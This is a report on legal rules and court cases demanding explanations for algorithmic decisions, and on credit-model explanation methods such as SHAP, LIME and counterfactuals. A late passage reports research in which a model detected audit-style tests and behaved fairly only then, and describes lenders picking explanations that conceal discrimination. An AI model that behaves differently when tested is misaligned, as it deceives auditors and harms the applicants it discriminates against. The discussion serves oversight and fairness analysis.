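| August draft | Counterpart in federal credit law |
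|---|---|
| Reasons must be specific; "internal standards or policies" will not do | Regulation B, in nearly the same words |
| Reasons must be accurate | Official comments on Regulation B |
| The notice must disclose any fact that caused an automatic denial | Official comments on Regulation B |
| If information was missing, the notice must list what the deployer needed | Similar to Regulation B, but the deployer need not consider the new information unless she asks for human review |
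| A deployer that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons does not comply | The CFPB's withdrawn circular on complex algorithms |
| The notice must identify any inference behind a principal reason, and the data behind the inference | None |
| The notice must disclose any score behind a principal reason | The Fair Credit Reporting Act, but only for credit scores |
| The notice must describe the roles of the software, other systems and human reviewers | None |

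An employer's notice under the draft might include this invented passage:

> We did not select you for an interview. Software scored you 38 out of 100 for likelihood of staying two years, and a recruiter considered this score together with your application. The principal reason was the software's prediction that you would leave early, based on the length of your last three jobs and your distance from our warehouse.

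This is much more useful than "length of employment". The applicant can see that the employer rejected her over a guess about her future, which facts led to the guess, and that a person was involved. She could point out that one of the jobs was a fixed-term contract. But she would not learn how much each fact counted or how heavily the recruiter relied on the score.

Some of the department's examples are less informative. It would accept "health condition information" as a specific reason, although that could mean any illness. A sample notice for a partial scholarship lists "financial information contained in your bank statements", so the student can't tell whether the problem was her savings, her spending or something else.

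The draft also gives little guidance on rankings. In one example, an employer's software picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview, and the other 77 are due a notice. The applicant in 11th place may have had no particular weakness and might have got an interview in a different week. Regulation B's official comments specify averages for lenders to compare an applicant with when choosing the principal reasons, but the draft has no equivalent.

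If she asks for more information, the deployer must name every source of the data, including the original source and any intermediary. That would have helped the renters whose eviction records came to TransUnion from LexisNexis Risk. She can also get the inputs about her and the software's final score, rank or recommendation.

The draft makes human review more demanding than the act does. The reviewer may not use ADMT, must give reasons specific to the evidence, and must answer within 45 days. The deployer must suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime where possible. How much the reviewer must do depends on the case. When a shop refuses a customer its credit card, the reviewer may only need to check that the software worked properly and that her credit score was too low. When a landlord won't renew a lease because of rule violations that were not the tenant's fault, the reviewer must consider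 her evidence, unless the landlord shows that doing so is impossible or could not change the result.

### A gap for renters and job applicants

Under the August draft, companies that must already send a notice under federal credit law can meet Colorado's disclosure duty by adding details of the software and the recipient's rights to that notice. This works well for lenders, because Regulation B already requires them to give reasons.

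But landlords and employers who rely on a consumer report send notices under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which does not require reasons. Under the draft's shortcut, a landlord who rejected someone over a tenant-screening score could apparently leave out the principal reasons, but would have to include them if the score were based only on the application form. The shortcut in the Colorado act is narrower, covering only creditors whose federal notice also satisfies Colorado's requirements. Unless the final rules correct this, people in Carmen Arroyo's position could request the data but might still not get an explanation.

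### When one company's system contains another's

The draft uses the term "midstream developer" for a company that builds someone else's covered ADMT into its own product and supplies that product to others. This company must obtain the original developer's documentation and make it available to the next company. The department's example is an application that uses another company's large language model.

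This addresses a problem in the housing cases, where one company made the decision and another understood the software. However, most of the documentation covers the system in general, including its intended uses, training data and known limitations. To explain one applicant's rejection, the deployer needs to know what led to that result. Under the draft, developers must include instructions for determining this only "as appropriate".

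There may also be no documentation to pass on. Under the act, a developer must provide documentation only if it marketed, configured, licensed or otherwise supplied its system for consequential decisions, so the maker of a general-purpose model that forbids such uses might not have to provide any. The deployer would still have to explain the decision, and the draft would not excuse it for being unable to. It might therefore have to stop using the product for these decisions.

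### The dispute over human involvement

In August the department proposed two alternative tests for when software materially influences a person's decision. Both presumed influence in some circumstances and let the company rebut the presumption. The second was easier for companies to satisfy, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, wanted a test based on human involvement. It also asked the department to accept that automatically selecting people for human review is not material influence.

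The department chose the second test in an interim draft on October 6. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed this but objected to the presumption that remained. The draft presumes that software influenced a decision if its output concerns the person, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the decision is consistent with it. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption also applies when a careful reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the software.

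The company can still rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently considered substantial information. As with Uber's staff reviews, only the company has this evidence, so it makes sense to ask the company for it.

Crenshaw also wanted to exclude tools that only apply cut-offs or "if-then" rules set by people, arguing that they involve no discretion. This could exclude a filter like CrimSAFE, although Arroyo clearly needed an explanation of its result. The interim draft already lets companies rebut the presumption with consistently applied cut-offs, which could leave many people in her situation without a notice.

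The Chamber's practical objections are stronger. The interim draft presumes that a deployer knows its vendors' sources, but it may be unable to trace data through several brokers. The deployer would also have 15 days to list every third party holding relevant data that it does not hold. Crenshaw proposed naming only categories of source, but a renter told only that the error came from "public records" would not know where to send a correction. His fallback, naming the company that directly supplied the data, would at least tell her whom to contact first. He also warned that people could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer a model. That is a real risk for fraud detection, but one applicant's score reveals little about a model with many inputs.

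Other business groups, including banking groups, told the attorney general at an October 26 hearing that the rules might conflict with existing laws and left too little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

Advocacy groups thought the rules were too weak. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the department to close loopholes in the act itself (EPIC (2026)). According to EPIC, its counsel, Kara Williams, testified in October that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asked more specifically for reasons tied to the particular decision and records of what human reviewers actually considered, because people cannot use a right to review unless they can identify what to challenge. Thornhill's point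 applies to the scholarship notice, which states what the college looked at but gives the student almost nothing to dispute.

### Whether Colorado's rules are in force

Colorado's attorney general accepted comments until the October hearing and must adopt final rules by January 1, 2027, according to his office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. He does not appear to have adopted them yet, so the details could still change.

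xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 over Colorado's 2024 law, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the law over the summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended in October.

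The order Scace describes concerned the old law, and its effect on the new one is less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that the pending case could delay the January start. Weiser, however, seems to expect to enforce the new act. In a letter accompanying the interim draft, his office promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber wants a delay of at least twelve months instead, because such a promise does not bind the office later.

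### California's narrower rules

California's regulations are final and apply only when technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A decision falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the technology's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has authority to decide differently.

If the recruiter in the earlier example understood the score of 38, read the application properly and could still have invited the applicant, California's rules would not cover the rejection. Colorado's interim draft would presume that the score influenced the rejection unless the employer showed that the recruiter had judged independently. California also exempts smaller businesses that do not deal heavily in personal data, and its rules do not cover insurance or public benefits. Colorado's act applies to organisations of any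 size, including non-profits.

When California's rules do apply, they give people more information before the decision. The business must tell people, at or before the time it collects their data for the system, which categories of data affect the output, how it uses the output, and what role humans play. After the decision, they can ask how the system processed their information, including its parameters and the specific output, and how the business used that output. This comes closer to explaining the system's logic than Colorado's act does, but people have to request it.

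The business must also either let her opt out in favour of another process or let her appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. An opt-out could protect her even if nobody can explain the system. But this requirement has exceptions, including one for hiring and admissions tools that only assess a person's ability to perform and that work without unlawful discrimination. Many rejected job applicants may therefore have neither option.

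### The suit against Eightfold

Job applicants are also trying to use a much older law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In January 2026, two applicants sued Eightfold in California, arguing that the candidate scores its software produces for employers are consumer reports under the Act. The CFPB took a similar view of hiring scores in a 2024 circular that it has since withdrawn.

The central question is whether Eightfold assembles or evaluates information about applicants for employers, as a background-check company does, or only supplies software that employers use on their own data. Eightfold has responded that it uses data from candidates and its customers and does not scrape social media.

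The classification matters because the Act is stricter about employment than about housing or credit. An employer must give an applicant a copy of a consumer report before rejecting her because of it. If the scores count as consumer reports, she could challenge a mistake while the job was still open, whereas a Colorado notice might arrive 30 days after the decision. The bar on private suits in *Perry* does not cover this duty, because it is in a different section of the Act. But the employer would not have to give reasons, so the applicant might see a score of two out of five and not know what had lowered it.

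## What explanation do courts demand when a government relies on an algorithm?

Most of the notices described so far arrive after the decision and few delay it, but governments face a stricter rule. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts treat many public jobs as property, along with benefits that someone already receives. Before ending either, a state must usually give the person notice and a chance to object, whether a caseworker or a computer made the decision.

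### Notice before the money stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how New York City ended welfare payments. The city sent recipients a letter with its reasons at least seven days beforehand, and they could reply in writing. But they could argue their case in person only at a hearing after the payments had stopped. The Court held that this was too late for someone who might have nothing to live on in the meantime. The city had to give notice "detailing the reasons for a proposed termination" and, before stopping payments, hold a hearing where the recipient could speak and question witnesses. The official who made the decision had to state the reasons for it and the evidence behind it.

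The Court wanted welfare recipients to be able to show that the city had its facts wrong or had misapplied a rule. Recipients need to see the rule to argue that an official misapplied it, whereas a lender can give "length of employment" as a reason without disclosing its rule.

Justice Black objected in dissent that states would have to keep paying people they believed had no right to the money. The majority conceded that states could probably never recover these payments, but thought states could limit the cost by holding hearings quickly.

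The Court declined to extend the right to a prior hearing in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which concerned Social Security disability payments. It weighed three factors:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much a further safeguard would help
- the government's interests, including the cost of that safeguard

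In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability payments before a hearing because the payments did not depend on financial need and a recipient who later won would get full back pay.

The second *Mathews* factor, the risk of error, matters most for algorithms. Evidence that a government's formula often makes mistakes can entitle people to more explanation, whereas a lender owes the same notice however accurate its model is.

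### Idaho's disability budgets

About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities were in an Idaho programme that paid for home care through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. An assessor recorded each person's needs, and the state's software converted that record into an annual budget. For one woman, the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then adjusted the total for her other needs.

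When the state cut people's budgets in 2011, federal judge Lynn Winmill blocked the cuts because the notices did not explain them. He also rejected a second notice the state proposed. According to his ruling, quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014), the second notice told people that several factors "may have affected" their budgets but not which ones had. The notices came with copies of the assessment and the calculation, but a breakdown of this year's budget doesn't show why it is lower than last year's.

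The state's third notice was better, but Winmill rejected it in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a 2016 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho. The notice let the assessor tick a box to show that she had "observed or verified" a change. That was adequate if she had seen for herself that a man had become better at getting dressed. But if she had relied on someone else's comments, she could tick the same box without saying where the information came from, and he would not know what to dispute.

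Participants also needed to see how the assessor had scored them. The assessor filled in a booklet of about 20 pages and copied the scores by hand onto worksheets, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let participants look at the booklet but not copy it or use it at an appeal hearing, because the booklet's publisher held the copyright and feared lost sales. Winmill weighed this under *Mathews* and ordered the state to let people use the pages they needed, under a confidentiality order if necessary.

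Winmill then examined the formula itself. The state had started with 3,512 people's records, but so many contained errors or gaps that it used only 733 to build the formula. It knew that it should recalibrate the formula every year but had not done so. By the state's own estimates, the budget was too low for 10% to 15% of participants. When staff could still reconsider budgets, they raised 62% of those they reconsidered. Winmill held that the formula was unreliable enough to violate due process, and ordered the state to plan improvements and regular tests. The notice rules for lenders don't require a formula to be reliable or tested, so a lender can comply with them by truthfully explaining the output of a bad formula.

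He also required the state to write a definition of "health and safety", the previously undefined standard for raising a budget on appeal. The state also had to ensure that every participant who appealed had a competent helper. One of its service coordinators had testified that most of her clients couldn't read the notice.

Although the plaintiffs won, Idaho has still not implemented the fair system it agreed to develop in 2016, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page. In 2024, the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

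### Teacher scores that nobody could recompute

Houston's school district used a program called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and sought to dismiss teachers with low scores. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its code secret from the teachers and the district. The district never checked the scores.

Public school teachers facing dismissal have a right to know the cause in enough detail to show any error in it. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the school district had given teachers a general description of the scoring method and a list of their pupils. It conceded that nobody could recompute a score from this information. The teachers' own expert had failed to do so with far more access.

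The court relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over urine tests for drugs. They could not have their samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court had held that the controllers were entitled to test the results for themselves, and that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. The Houston court reasoned that teachers needed the same opportunity to test their scores.

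Each teacher's score also depended on how her pupils compared with other teachers' pupils, so a mistake in one score could affect all the others. A teacher who wanted to check her score would therefore need data on all the teachers. When the district learned of a mistake, it would not promptly correct it, partly because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the whole analysis.

The district argued that due process did not entitle teachers to SAS's trade secrets. The court agreed, but concluded that the remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". European law lets an official inspect the secret material and decide how much the person may see. The Houston court's approach requires no such official, but a government may have to stop using a secret formula.

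A score that teachers can recompute might still measure teaching poorly. The court treated that as a separate question, and the teachers lost on it because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". For due process, a score counted as accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly from the right data.

The ruling also has limited authority. A magistrate judge refused to decide the due process claim in the district's favour before trial, and the parties settled in October 2017, so no higher court reviewed the recomputation test. But the American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended dismissals over these scores because Houston had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard.

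### Automatic cuts to food aid and home care

Michigan compared the names of people on food aid with a database of felony warrants. When the names matched, its system closed the person's file and generated a notice. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), Walter Barry, a mentally disabled man in Detroit, was getting $186 a month when he learned that he would lose it over a "criminal justice disqualification". The warrant was for another man. Courthouse News Service reported that Barry received four notices and confirmed this before a judge after each one.

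The phrase was as uninformative as the "Record(s) Found" that CrimSAFE showed Mikhail Arroyo's property manager. It also hid Michigan's legal mistake of disqualifying people who had a warrant but were not fleeing from it. The Sixth Circuit upheld an order that barred Michigan from cutting people off over a warrant alone and required adequate notices, according to Justia's summary of *Barry v. Lyon* (2016). The ACLU of Michigan's *Food Assistance Cut Off Without Due Process* estimates that about 20,000 people were eligible for past or future food aid as a result.

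The first successful state-court challenge in Arkansas concerned a different kind of notice. For years, nurses had decided how many hours of home care each disabled Medicaid recipient needed. In 2016 the state replaced their judgment with an algorithm that used 286 questions to sort people into 23 tiers, and nurses could not move anyone to another tier. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, went from 40 hours of care a week to 19. She testified that she had gone without food and sat in soiled clothing.

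The state had told recipients that only the programme's name was changing and that they would "continue to receive the same services". Its public notice of the new rules did not mention the algorithm either. State law requires such a notice to describe what an agency proposes to do. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court relied on that requirement to uphold a temporary order protecting Jones and six others. The court did not have to decide whether the state had given each of them adequate reasons.

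An agency can fix this sort of mistake without explaining anything to an individual. In May 2018 a judge banned the algorithm until the state properly adopted rules for it, and legislators approved an emergency rule the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The state later issued a new rule, and the judge lifted the ban.

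A federal court had already dealt with the individual notices in *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016). It ordered Arkansas to explain in plain terms why it was reducing someone's care, with specific references to the algorithm and to her health conditions, as the Eighth Circuit's *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022) recounts. The invented notice below combines that order with what Winmill required in Idaho:

> From November 1, we plan to reduce your care from 40 hours a week to 28. Last year our assessor recorded that you needed total support to use the toilet. This year she recorded that you need only some assistance, because your daughter told her that you can manage with a handrail. This moved you from tier 9 to tier 6. We have enclosed the scoring sheets. If you appeal by October 25, you will keep your 40 hours until we have held a hearing.

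This notice identifies the change, its source and its effect, whereas a lender's notice might give only "level of assistance needed" as the reason. She can therefore reply that her daughter was describing a good day, and she keeps her care during the dispute.

But software can override that last protection. Arkansas had to continue people's care if they appealed in time, yet three people who did so lost their care for two to three months. The state called this a mistake. The plaintiffs alleged that its computers were programmed to make the cuts within ten days of a notice, whether or not the person had appealed. The state settled for $460,000, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

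Before the settlement, the Eighth Circuit had held that the right to adequate notice was "clearly established", so the officials could not get the claims against them as individuals dismissed by arguing that the law was unclear. In *Safeco*, by contrast, an insurer avoided liability for a wilful violation partly because no court or agency had yet given authoritative guidance. Officials who adopt a new algorithm are less able to use this defence, because their duty to explain long predates the technology.

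A federal judge in Tennessee reached a similar result in *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024). The state had used an automated system to decide who remained eligible for Medicaid, and the judge ruled that the way the state ended people's coverage violated Medicaid law and due process.

### A secret score in a criminal sentence

The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted much less disclosure in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis to prison had seen his scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him at high risk of reoffending. Its maker would not reveal how the program weighted the factors in those scores.

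Loomis argued that he could not check the COMPAS scores. The court replied that he could check his answers to the questionnaire and the public records that supplied the other inputs, and that the judge had independent reasons for the sentence. It allowed judges to consider the scores but not to make them the deciding factor. It also required reports containing the scores to carry warnings, including that the formula was secret and that no study had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

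This is hard to reconcile with the Houston ruling, since a prison sentence is at least as serious as losing a job. Neither checking the inputs nor warning the judge would reveal an error in the calculation. The best distinction is that the COMPAS score was supposed to be only one consideration. Houston made the same argument about its teacher scores, but the court did not believe it, because the district had set a goal of removing at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

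### Whom the standard binds

Outside *Loomis*, the courts that applied due process mainly asked whether the affected person could verify and challenge the result. The explanation a person needs for this depends on where the mistake might be. Barry needed the details of the warrant, Idaho's participants needed the scoring pages, and Houston's teachers needed to be able to repeat the calculation.

These constitutional duties bind only governments. SAS owed Houston's teachers no explanation, although it could lose the district's business by refusing. A private lender or landlord can use an equally secret score without violating the Constitution, and must explain it only as far as other laws require.

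The person must also stand to lose something that the Constitution protects. A Houston teacher on a fixed-term contract had a protected interest in her job only until the term ended. If a public housing agency used an AI agent to end a woman's tenancy, she could probably demand the evidence and a hearing before she had to leave. The woman whom the private letting agent dropped would have no such claim.

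## Are the reasons in today's notices accurate and useful?

Houston's teachers won because nobody could recompute their scores, but a lender can usually rerun a machine-learning model as often as it likes. Changing one detail of an application at a time gives it plenty of evidence about why the model refused someone. The hard part is condensing that evidence into a few reasons that are true of the model and useful to the applicant.

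### How a lender gets reasons from a model

On a scorecard, a given length of employment earns the same number of points whatever else the applicant wrote. A machine-learning model learns patterns from past customers' records, and the effect of one input can depend on the others. For example, high card balances might matter a great deal if the applicant has just missed a payment but little if they always pay on time. The lender therefore can't read the reasons for a decision off a table of points.

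Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a way round this problem. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure. The lender takes four steps:

1. It groups the model's inputs into factors that make sense as reasons, so that several measures of credit history become one factor.
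2. It chooses a reference profile, which describes an applicant the model would approve.
3. It divides the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors.
4. It names the factors with the largest shares.

The lender makes this division using Shapley values, which game theorists devised to share a team's winnings among its players. The lender starts with the reference profile and replaces its factors one at a time with the applicant's, noting how much each replacement changes the score. The changes can depend on the order of replacement, so the lender repeats this for every possible order. A factor's Shapley value is the average change it makes across all the orders.

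Suppose a model uses two factors, credit utilisation and missed payments, and measures risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. The reference profile has log-odds of −3, a default risk of about 5%. Replacing only its credit utilisation with the applicant's raises the log-odds to −2.5, and replacing only its missed payments raises them to −2. Replacing both gives the applicant's own log-odds of −0.5, a default risk of about 38%.

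| Order of replacement | Added by utilisation | Added by missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, then missed payments | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Missed payments, then utilisation | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The Shapley values add up to 2.5, the whole gap between the applicant and the reference profile. Missed payments have the larger share, so they would come first in the notice. If the factors did not interact, the order in which they were considered would not matter, and each share would be a difference in points, as in Regulation B's two methods for scorecards. Those methods date from 1982. In a since-archived blog post, *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*, the CFPB acknowledged that lenders might be unsure how to apply them to newer models.

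Calculating Shapley values exactly becomes impractical when a model has hundreds of inputs, so many lenders use SHAP, a software package that estimates them. Another method, LIME, makes many small changes to an application and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs.

### When the notice leaves out the best correction

Shapley values can rank a factor low even though correcting it would help the applicant most. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of an applicant with four weaknesses. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to her log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency (overdue debts) adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in her file. Shapley values split the 4 equally between credit history and utilisation, so these two rank last at 2 each, even though correcting either one would remove the full 4.

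| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if she corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The calculation splits the joint effect of 4 equally between credit history and utilisation. A notice with two reasons would therefore name delinquency and inquiries. If the credit bureau had misreported her utilisation, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

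Suppose she needs to lower her log-odds by 3.5 to qualify. Correcting her utilisation would be enough, but if she relied on the notice, she would have to address both delinquency and inquiries. A notice with four reasons would avoid this problem only because the example has just four factors.

The lender could instead rank factors by how much each correction would help on its own. That rule fails when either of two weaknesses alone would do as much damage as both together, like the bankruptcy and low income in the earlier example. Correcting only one changes nothing, so the rule would give both a value of zero and might leave them out of the notice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender needs a reason to prefer one ranking, and that the mathematics of Shapley values doesn't provide one. Regulation B doesn't either, since it requires lenders to state the principal reasons but doesn't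 define how to divide a joint effect.

### How the comparison changes the reasons

The reasons given also depend on the reference profile the applicant is compared with. Nair and colleagues illustrated their procedure with a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a profile close to the approval threshold, because it shows the applicant where she fell short of qualifying, not of excelling. Many different profiles are close to the threshold, however, so this still leaves a choice of which to use.

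Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the choice of comparison group matters. They simulated credit records, so they knew each applicant's true risk. In each of five simulated populations, they compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen first at random and then for their similarity to the refused applicant. The leading reason differed between the two comparisons for 32% of applicants.

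By contrast, when they kept the comparison but replaced the trained model with the true risk formula, the leading reason stayed the same for 93%. The choice of comparison therefore affected the reasons much more than the model's errors did.

One applicant in the simulation had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available card limit. The random group was also using 53% on average, so card use contributed almost nothing and delinquency was the leading reason. Everyone in the similar group had been overdue at some point, but they were using only 27% of their limits, so card use became the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large. Both reasons are accurate, since each is based on a comparison with a different group.

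The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. Yet compared with the random group, the age of the credit file was the only factor besides delinquency that counted against the applicant. The researchers had built the simulation so that, among heavy card users, people with newer files were less risky. If the notice gave only "length of credit history", almost anyone would assume the history was too short, when for this applicant it was too long.

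### Tests on real credit records

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study with the nonprofit FinRegLab, is the largest test of these tools on real credit records. It used US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to build several models, from a simple logistic regression, which resembles a scorecard, to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The study selected 3,000 credit card applicants with a predicted default risk above 10% and treated them as refused. Five companies' tools and four versions of free software each identified four inputs that had driven each refusal.

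Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers tested the answers indirectly. They looked for applicants who closely matched the refused applicant on the four named inputs. If those inputs explained the refusal, the model should have refused the matching applicants too. The researchers also changed the four inputs, generally in the refused applicant's favour, and checked whether the model would approve her. The results below are averages for the complex models.

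| How the tool chose the four inputs | Matching applicants the model accepted | Refused applicants it approved after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest effects against the applicant | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

The SHAP tools in the table did far better than chance, while LIME did barely better than chance. Other SHAP tools did worse because they selected the inputs with the largest effects in either direction, so they could include one that had helped the applicant. LIME did considerably better on the logistic regression than on the complex models.

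Even the good tools were more reliable at identifying inputs typical of refused applicants than at identifying changes that would get those applicants approved. One reason is that people who match on four inputs tend to be alike in other ways. Someone who has missed several mortgage payments probably scores low on related inputs too, and improving four of several hundred inputs doesn't change the rest.

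The tools also disagreed with each other. On the complex models, two tools that both chose the largest adverse SHAP values shared an average of only 1.8 of their four inputs, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. Grouping the inputs by type of information, such as severe delinquency or loan balance, raised the SHAP tools' average to about 2.3. So some of the disagreement was between inputs that mean nearly the same thing, which would not matter much in a letter. But broad groups raise agreement partly by making the reasons vaguer, and the law requires specific reasons.

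Blattner and Spiess could not test the wording of actual notices, because the credit bureau required them to hide the names of some inputs. Even with an accurate tool, a lender could translate the output badly and send an inaccurate notice.

In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) tested whether SHAP results stay the same when a model is retrained. They trained 100 models on the same records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, changing only the random numbers used in training. The models were about equally accurate, but SHAP ranked some variables more consistently than others, depending on their importance. The rankings covered all customers together, so the study does not show how often an individual applicant's reasons would change, which is what matters for a notice.

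### Picking a convenient reason

Sebastian Bordt and three co-authors argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that a lender with several defensible explanations for a denial can choose the one that suits it. The lender and the rejected applicant may have opposing interests, and the lender controls the model, the explanation method and the comparison. Shanklin and colleagues, citing that paper, write that ambiguity can let the provider select an explanation that is difficult to contest.

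Suppose a lender's model counts heavily against cleaners, and the lender wants to hide this. If it compares each refused cleaner only with approved cleaners, occupation is the same on both sides, so its Shapley value is exactly zero. The notice would list the applicant's savings and utilisation instead, and the arithmetic behind it would be correct. She would need to see the results of other comparisons to discover the problem. Requiring the lender to choose its method in advance would stop it from picking a different explanation for each awkward case, but it could still choose a method that hides occupation every time.

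A lender could also deceive the software. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial applications, which may combine details that rarely occur together in real ones. Darapaneni and colleagues describe research from 2020 in which a model detected when it was being tested this way and produced fair results only then. An auditor who relied on either tool could conclude that such a model was fair even though it discriminated against real applicants.

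Still, the best tools in the FinRegLab study did much better than random choice, and in the simulation most applicants kept the same leading reason when the comparison changed. An applicant who receives a list of reasons, however, cannot tell whether another reasonable method would have given her a different list.

### Reasons a person can act on

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed an alternative in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They argued that people mainly need to understand a decision, contest it or get a different result in future, and that a counterfactual explanation can help with all three without describing how the model works. To produce one, the lender searches for the smallest change to the application that would make it succeed. To compare changes in different inputs, it divides each change by how much that input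 typically varies between people.

In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a counterfactual search would find that correcting the utilisation figure alone was enough, which the ranking by Shapley values obscured. It would also identify cases where an applicant had to correct two factors together. Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several counterfactuals, since one might be easy for a particular person and another impossible.

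Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan questioned both approaches in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). They argued that explanations which highlight a few factors are useful as advice only under assumptions that are easy to overlook:

- **Each factor corresponds to something a person can do.** An applicant cannot simply raise her income. She might have to change jobs, which would reset her length of employment and could lower her score.
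- **Data on other people shows how hard a change is.** If incomes typically vary by $20,000 and time in a job by four years, the calculation treats a $5,000 raise as equal to one more year in the job. For someone on a fixed-term contract, the extra year may be impossible.
- **The change affects only this decision.** She could reduce her card balance by postponing dental treatment, but the loan might not be worth it.
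- **The model stays the same and behaves simply.** The lender may replace it before she reapplies. More of a good thing may also stop helping, and a change that gets her approved may still leave her with an expensive loan.

A lender could try to meet these objections by learning more about her life. Barocas and his co-authors point out the paradox that it would then have to collect intrusive information to respect her freedom to choose. It would also gain more influence over which changes she considered. More detailed advice might also reveal more of the model, which lenders usually want to keep secret.

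This criticism is strongest when a notice is supposed to tell an applicant what to do next, and weaker when she wants to check a fact or challenge the lender. She may be unable to change her age or the date of an old bankruptcy, but she still needs to know that the lender used that information, particularly if the lender has it wrong.

The FinRegLab study suggests that the advice would be hard to produce. Blattner and Spiess asked companies for realistic changes, preferably no more than four, that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, the suggestions worked for 80% of applicants on average, with about eight changes each. For one of the complex models, a neural network, they worked for only 27%, even with an average of 137 changes. One tool succeeded with 98% of applicants on another complex model, but it needed an average of 235 changes per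 person, too many for a useful letter.

Some of those changes would happen together, since paying off a card improves several inputs at once. The study did not fully account for this, so it may have made approval look harder than it is. It may also have made approval look easier than it is, because paying off a card with a personal loan improves one input and worsens another.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) proposes ranking each factor by the probability that changing it would get the applicant approved. This addresses what the paper calls "reasons without recourse", where an applicant could change everything the notice mentions and still be denied. The method can also flag applicants for whom approval is difficult or impossible, which would spare them months of pointless effort.

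A US lender would still have to disclose the principal reasons for its decision, so it could not replace them with a list of what the applicant could change. It could send both lists. The letter would be longer, but the lender would no longer have to use one short list for both purposes.

### Whether notices help the people who receive them

An accurate, practical reason is of little use to someone who misunderstands it. *Credit where credit is due* (2025), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes an online experiment in which people judged credit decisions that an algorithm had helped to make. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data about the applicant, and others because its logic was flawed. The researchers gave people different kinds of explanation and tested whether they could spot the errors.

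The kind of explanation significantly affected how well people judged the decisions, but the effect depended on the type of error. Listing the data the algorithm had used made people worse at spotting incorrect data but better at challenging flawed logic, according to *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by the Australian finance trade association AFIA. People welcomed the extra information and felt more confident disagreeing with the algorithm, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025).

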